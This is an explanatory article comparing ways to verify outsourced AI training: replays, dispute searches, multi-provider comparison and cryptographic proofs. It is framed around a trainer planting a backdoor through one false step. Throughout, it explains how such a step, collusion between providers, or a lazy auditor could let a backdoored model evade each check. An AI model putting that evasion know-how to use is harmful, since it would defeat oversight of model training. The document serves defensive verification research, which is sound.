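If the possible harm is large enough, an auditor should check the whole run. In the example of the $1 million run, a backdoor could cause $1 billion of damage, and one trainer in 1,000 cannot be deterred. Each additional 1% of the run, including the last, costs $10,000 to replay and prevents $10,000 of harm on average. A client who fears more than $1 billion of damage, or trusts trainers less, should therefore pay for a complete replay.

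The trainer can instead compute a cryptographic proof, which anyone can check without seeing the weights or the data. This removes the need for an honest auditor, but producing a proof still takes far more computation than a replay.

### Replaying the whole run

An auditor whose arithmetic matches the trainer's can start from the declared initial weights, run all 100,000 steps and compare a single hash with the trainer's at the end. Unlike a spot check, this replay never loads a checkpoint from the trainer's record, so the auditor's weights stay correct and a false step makes the trainer's weights differ from them. In the five-step example, the auditor would finish with a weight of 4 and the trainer with 6. If later steps brought both runs back to the same state, the delivered model would be the one honest training would have produced.

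With the trainer's checkpoints, an auditor can finish sooner by replaying all 1,000 segments at once on different machines. But if the machines belong to different auditors, every auditor has to be honest, because a bribed one who receives the false segment can pass it.

A full replay also finds every hardware fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that chips sometimes produce a wrong result without warning, about once in 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Training a model like Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, takes around 10 million chip-hours, so an honest run would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. A 1% spot check would cover only one to ten of them. A cheater could also claim that a false step was a hardware fault.

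The two sides can avoid this problem by running the replay alongside the training. When their hashes differ, they work out who made the mistake, and the trainer redoes the step if necessary before going on. Whether the wrong step was an accident then matters much less, because that step never reaches the finished model.

### Finding the disputed step in 17 rounds

If the trainer's and auditor's final hashes differ, at least one of them made a mistake, but the trainer can blame the auditor. A client who cannot afford to train the model cannot settle the dispute by training it again. A binary search can find the first step where the two runs disagree, and a referee can then settle the dispute by repeating only that step.

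Both parties agree on the state before step 1 and disagree on the state after step 100,000. The referee asks each for the hash of its state after step 50,000. If the hashes are the same, the runs must part somewhere in the second half. If they differ, the runs part somewhere in the first half. Each further question halves the range again. With step 70,050 false, the search goes like this:

| Round | Compare states after step | Hashes | Steps still in question |
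|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | same | 50,001–100,000 |
| 2 | 75,000 | different | 50,001–75,000 |
| 3 | 62,500 | same | 62,501–75,000 |
| 4 | 68,750 | same | 68,751–75,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 70,051 | different | 70,049–70,051 |
| 16 | 70,049 | same | 70,050–70,051 |
| 17 | 70,050 | different | 70,050 |

Seventeen rounds are enough because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$, which is more than 100,000. A run of a million steps would need 20.

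The referee then loads the state after step 70,049, which both sides accept, repeats step 70,050 and checks whose result is right. Lying during the search does not help the trainer, because wherever the search ends, the two sides agree on the state before a step and disagree on the state after it. At least one must therefore have that step wrong. Before the search, each side publishes a Merkle root of its states, so neither can change its answers later.

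The parties do not have to save every state. If they save a checkpoint every 100 steps, they can find the disputed segment in ten rounds. Both sides then rerun that segment, hash the state after each step, and find the disputed step in seven more rounds.

Srivastava and colleagues adapted this search from a design by Teutsch and Reitwießner for settling disputes on blockchains. Their referee has enough computing power for at most about one pass through the data, and can penalise the trainer for a false step or the auditor for a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. Using the rounding logs that keep different chips in agreement, the trainer and auditor together needed about 2.5 to 3.1 times the computing time of one ordinary run.

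### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

For a large model, even one step may need more memory than the referee has, because the state alone can take up many gigabytes. Gensyn's *Verde* therefore continues the search inside the step.

A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, the referee starts by finding the first step where their training runs differ. To save rounds, each provider sends a batch of hashes at a time. With 100 hashes per round, the first round narrows 100,000 steps to 1,000, the second to 10 and the third to one. If the providers save 100 checkpoints, they have to rerun about 1% of the training during this search, and the checkpoints take up a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. With 20 checkpoints, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes, but the providers have to rerun 5% to 6%.

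The referee then compares the operations within the step, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. For each operation, the providers hash what goes in and what comes out. At the first operation where their records differ, there are three possibilities:

- They disagree about which operation comes next. The referee looks it up in the client's description of the model.
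- They disagree about an input. The referee traces it back to the checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both agreed, and sees which version matches.
- They agree on the inputs but not on the output. Only then does the referee calculate anything, and it has to repeat just that operation.

This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee could be the client, or perhaps a program on a blockchain. However, the largest platform for such programs has no built-in support for the kind of numbers that neural networks use.

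Most of the extra computation comes from the second training run. All parties also need identical arithmetic, which made training a model with 1 billion weights take 67% longer on a single data-centre chip. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. Two providers would therefore use between 3.3 and 4.5 times the computation of one ordinary run. The multiple can be higher when training uses many chips. Open-1B trained at about a fifth of normal speed, and two runs at that speed would use about ten times the computation of an ordinary one.

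### Why an auditor may stop looking

The dispute search finds a false step only if someone starts a dispute. *Verde* guarantees the correct result as long as one provider is honest. If all the providers are dishonest but return different results, the referee can expose all but one and will then accept the last one's false result. If they all return the same false result, there is no dispute.

The scheme from Srivastava and colleagues needs only one honest auditor among several, but the client calls in an auditor only when it suspects cheating. A well-made backdoor gives the client no reason to be suspicious, so audits have to be routine to catch this kind of cheating.

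Routine audits have an incentive problem. Suppose a full replay costs an auditor $1 million, and the auditor earns $20 million, taken from the trainer's deposit, for proving that a step is false. Replaying is profitable only if more than one run in 20 contains a false step. But if trainers expect a replay, they have little reason to cheat, and the auditor loses $1 million on almost every run. Eventually the auditor stops replaying, and cheating becomes profitable again. A fixed fee does not solve this, because an auditor can collect it and approve the run without replaying it.

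The client could secretly mix in records with a planted error and pay the reward to an auditor who finds it. Zhao and colleagues similarly use harmless variations to keep their verifiers attentive. But planting errors saves the client no money. For the auditor to break even on a $1 million replay with a $20 million reward, one record in 20 must contain an error, so the client pays an average of $1 million per record in rewards.

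A better remedy is for the auditor to publish the Merkle root of its own states before the trainer publishes anything. Someone who has not done the training cannot guess this root, so if the trainer's root matches it, at least one of the two did the training. The remaining danger is collusion, since a dishonest trainer can privately send its states to the auditor, who then doesn't have to do the training.

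The problem is smaller if the auditor has its own reasons to check. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a client using two competing providers to audit each other. A state that fears a rival's violations also has a reason to replay the rival's training, even if it has never found one. In either case, the trainer has to let the auditor use its data and weights, or both sides need a place they trust to run the replay.

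### Comparing providers without identical arithmetic

The backdoor test by Jia, Wyllie and colleagues does not require the providers to use identical arithmetic or even the same random seeds. If $n-1$ other providers repeat $m$ stretches of $k$ steps from the main provider's starting weights, the client gets $n$ versions of each stretch.

The client then measures how differently each pair of versions behaves. In most of the experiments, it covered parts of some test images and recorded how each model's answers changed. Honest versions differ only by chance, so the differences between them form a tight cluster. If the differences between the main provider's version and the others do not fit this cluster, the client rejects the main provider's version.

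The 99.6% detection rate came from about 2,000 steps halfway through training, with eight honest providers and eight that each planted a different backdoor. The method also worked with only three providers. Attackers who knew exactly how the client compared behaviour failed to pass as honest, but they could succeed if the client compared only the weights.

The method assumes that enough providers are honest and that the dishonest ones do not cooperate. If several dishonest providers returned the same backdoored model, the distances between their versions would also be small, and the client might mistake them for the honest group.

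The extra training comes to

$$m \cdot k \cdot (n-1)$$

steps. Repeating the whole of a 100,000-step run with three providers therefore takes 200,000 extra steps, plus the comparisons. This guarantees that the client examines the stretch with the false step, but not that it recognises the cheat. The tests used known kinds of backdoor, mostly in image classifiers. A backdoor that hardly changes behaviour on ordinary inputs might be closer to the honest versions. Identical arithmetic would expose it, with one extra run instead of two.

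### What a proof of training shows

Suppose the trainer has published hashes of the state before a step, the batch, and the state after the step. A proof of training shows that the trainer knows a state and a batch matching the first two hashes, and that the declared update rule turns them into a state matching the third. The auditor sees only the hashes and the proof. If the step is false, the trainer cannot produce a valid proof, except with a negligible probability such as $2^{-128}$.

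Each proof starts from the hash where the previous one ended, so proofs of all 100,000 steps cover the entire run. Some systems can combine them into a single short proof.

It may seem impossible to check a long calculation without repeating it, but a classic test for matrix multiplication, Freivalds' algorithm, shows how it can work. Suppose the trainer reports that $AB = C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}$$

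The auditor picks a random vector $r$, such as $(1, 2)$, and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$. Here $Br = (2, 7)$ and $A(Br) = (16, 34)$. Since $Cr$ is also $(16, 34)$, the product passes. If the trainer had written 13 instead of 12, $Cr$ would be $(16, 36)$ and the test would fail.

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, but the test takes only $3n^2$, which is about 5,500 times fewer when $n$ is 16,384. The test also catches a single wrong entry almost every time. If the auditor instead recalculated one random entry of $C$, the chance of finding the wrong one would be only $1/n^2$.

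The test needs exact arithmetic. With rounding, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ can differ slightly even if the product is correct. Most proof systems therefore convert the weights to whole numbers on a fixed scale and calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which needs no rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. A trainer can instead deliver the model produced by the proved calculation, but has to accept its lower precision.

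### What proofs of every step cost

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce, because the trainer has to encode and commit to a huge number of intermediate results. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves complete training steps, including the backward pass, which computes the gradient. According to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights, and checking the proof takes 0.13 seconds. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years, and many current language models are more than a thousand times larger than this classifier.

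Later systems can handle larger models because they prove only a kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the time it takes at about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights, on one data-centre chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA.

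At 250 seconds per step, proving a short fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take about three days, which a bank or hospital might accept. Proving 100,000 steps would take more than nine months, though several chips could share the work.

Proofs are still impractical for training a large model from scratch. In 2025, *Verde* put the cost of a proof at no less than 10,000 times that of the calculation, and Baker and colleagues estimated about 500,000 times for training. Even at the lower figure, proving a $1 million training run would cost $10 billion.

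### Proving a test result instead of the training

Some of the fastest recent figures are for proofs that do not cover the full training computation. Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Their proof leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates, so the time does not depend on the number of training steps.

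In the protocol, the trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so it cannot adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves how well the committed model predicts the texts, and the auditor never sees the weights. The reported times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, made with artificial data and texts of 512 tokens, rather than timings of one complete proof.

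Such a proof could show that a secret model has a promised ability, or that it does equally well on texts about different groups. It does not show how the trainer produced the weights. If someone altered them in step 70,050, the proof will correctly show how the altered model performs. It can reveal a backdoor only if the auditor's texts happen to contain the trigger. For example, a proof of the poisoned Pythia model's near-normal benchmark scores would have been valid.

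### Proofs of sampled steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of steps, which would take less computation than proving them all. They designed their system for training large language models from scratch but have not built it. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years.

Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the initial weights and a full description of each step. At every training step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model. Devices on the network cables separately hash the traffic between the machines. The auditor owns these devices or can at least authenticate them.

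The auditor commits to a secret random number at the start and reveals it only after the trainer's record is complete. This number determines the sample at three levels:

- which steps to check
- which layers to check within those steps
- which entries to check within each layer's matrices

The trainer recalculates the chosen steps and proves that the chosen entries are correct. These proofs follow the chips' real arithmetic, including the rounding, and do not reveal the data or the model's design. Rounding rules out Freivalds' test, so the auditor has to sample entries. On the researchers' assumptions about speed, proving every entry of one step for a model with 405 billion weights would take 1,024 chips about 170 years. Proving only the sampled entries takes about seven hours.

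The trainer's own overhead would be between 2% and 10%. Most of this comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, which the researchers measured at 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion weights. The rest is an estimate. They also note that nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. They call this the riskiest part of the plan, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the system.

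The design is good at catching large violations. If a trainer secretly uses twice the declared amount of data, about half of the steps contain undeclared batches, and checking the data in seven random steps catches this 99% of the time. The network devices would also detect extra steps, because each step produces a fixed traffic pattern. This could address Berghoff's concern about segments with more steps than reported, provided the extra training happens on the machines the auditor watches. The researchers estimate that checking a limit on total compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run.

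### How the sample treats a rare deviation

By default, the auditor checks 4,605 entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

This figure applies only if the auditor is checking the right matrix in the right step. It also depends on how many entries are wrong. If 0.1% are wrong, the sample misses all of them 1% of the time. If a single entry is wrong in a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384, the sample includes it about 0.014% of the time.

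Changing one entry may not be enough for a useful backdoor, so the choice of which steps to check is the bigger weakness. The researchers' main example has 1,000 sampled steps. If 1% of all steps are false, the sample misses all of them with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. If only one of 100,000 steps is false, the sample includes it 1% of the time. According to an appendix to the paper, the chance of catching one well-chosen false step is roughly the number of sampled steps divided by the total.

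A proof covering a whole step costs about $14,000, so proving this 1%, or 1,000 steps, would cost $14 million, which is 14% of a $100 million training budget.

The researchers also suggest a mix that costs only about $326,000. It contains 10 proofs of whole steps, 100 proofs of six neighbouring layers, 500 of one layer and 10,000 of a single operation. Suppose the trainer alters one weight matrix in one step. The model has 126 layers with seven large matrices each, or 882 in total. If the auditor chooses everything at random, the chance of checking the altered matrix in the right step is at most about

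$$\frac{10}{100{,}000} + \frac{100 \times 6 + 500}{126 \times 100{,}000} + \frac{10{,}000}{882 \times 100{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

That is lower than the 1% from replaying 10 of 1,000 segments, because most of the proofs check very little of a step.

At the same price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the cost of the training. This is far below the older estimates, and a state might pay it for an especially sensitive model. Each proof would still check only a sample of the entries. The researchers mention an upgrade that would link proofs of every step into one, but they do not consider it ready.

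### Why one error has to spread

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present their design as an extension of the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a computer science result from the 1990s. Roughly, the theorem says that someone can write a proof of a correct computation so that a checker needs to read only a few random places in it. If the computation contains even one error, the checker will detect it with a fixed probability, however long the computation is.

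The theorem requires the proof to be written in a special way that makes a single error show up in many places. An ordinary training record does not have this property, so the theorem does not apply to spot checks of one.

A small error-correcting code shows the difference. Take a record of three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Instead of storing only these, store every possible sum of them, writing 0 for an even sum and 1 for an odd one. Now change $b$ from 0 to 1:

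| Stored place | Original record (1, 0, 1) | Changed record (1, 1, 1) | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | no |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | **yes** |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | no |
| $a+b$ | 1 | 0 | **yes** |
| $a+c$ | 0 | 0 | no |
| $b+c$ | 1 | 0 | **yes** |
| $a+b+c$ | 0 | 1 | **yes** |

Changing one bit of the record changes four of the seven places in the code. Someone who compares one place at random therefore has a 57% chance of noticing, up from 33% with the plain record. As records get longer, that chance falls towards zero with the plain record but stays above half with the code.

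A cheater might alter the entry in only one of the seven places, so that the list no longer matches any record. The checker can catch this by testing whether the entries are consistent with one another. For example, the entries for $a$ and $b$ must add up to the entry for $a+b$.

This code is unusable for long records because its length doubles with each added bit. Practical proof systems use much shorter codes based on polynomials.

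An auditor does not have a correct record to compare with, so a proof of a computation has to encode the rules as well as the results. Let $e_i$ be the difference between the recorded result of step $i$ and the result that the update rule requires, treated as a single number. In an honest run, every $e_i$ is zero. Now combine them with random multipliers, using remainders after division by a large prime $p$:

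$$S = r_1e_1 + r_2e_2 + \cdots + r_Te_T$$

If only step 70,050 is false, $S$ equals $r_{70{,}050}\,e_{70{,}050}$, which is zero only if the multiplier $r_{70{,}050}$ is zero, and the chance of that is $1/p$. Checking this one number therefore catches a single false step among 100,000 almost every time, just as Freivalds' test catches a single wrong entry.

Calculating $S$ is difficult. An auditor who does it directly has to replay every step to work out every $e_i$. A proof system avoids this by having the trainer encode the whole computation so that the auditor can check the combination from a few places. That encoding accounts for much of the computation needed to prove every step.

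A false step in a training record changes all the later weights, but the later steps still pass their checks, so the error doesn't spread in the way the PCP theorem needs. The proposed system uses an error-spreading code inside each proof, which stops the trainer from proving a false statement about a step the auditor has chosen. It uses no such code across the steps, so the theorem does not improve the auditor's chance of choosing the false step.

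### Costs and chances compared

The table describes a hypothetical run of 100,000 steps, one of which is false. Overhead figures are multiples of an ordinary training run and include only the checking and any slowdown it causes.

| Method | Extra cost | What it relies on | Chance of catching the false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 10 in 1,000 segments | 0.01 | An honest auditor and an unpredictable draw | 1% |
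| Full replay with rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 1.5–2.1, on small models | One honest auditor who does the work | Practically 100% |
| Two providers and a referee (*Verde*) | 2.3–3.5 on one chip, about 9 at Open-1B's speed | One honest provider and identical arithmetic | Practically 100% |
| Three providers repeating everything (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues) | 2, plus comparisons | Enough honest providers and no collusion | High, but unproven for a one-step change |
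| Proof of every step | 10,000 or more for full training | Sound cryptography, but no honest auditor | Practically 100% |
| Proofs of 1,000 sampled steps (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 0.16–0.24, estimated | A system that nobody has built yet | 1% |
| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | One to two minutes of proving per test text | Test texts that reveal the change | Unknown, and close to zero for a well-hidden backdoor |
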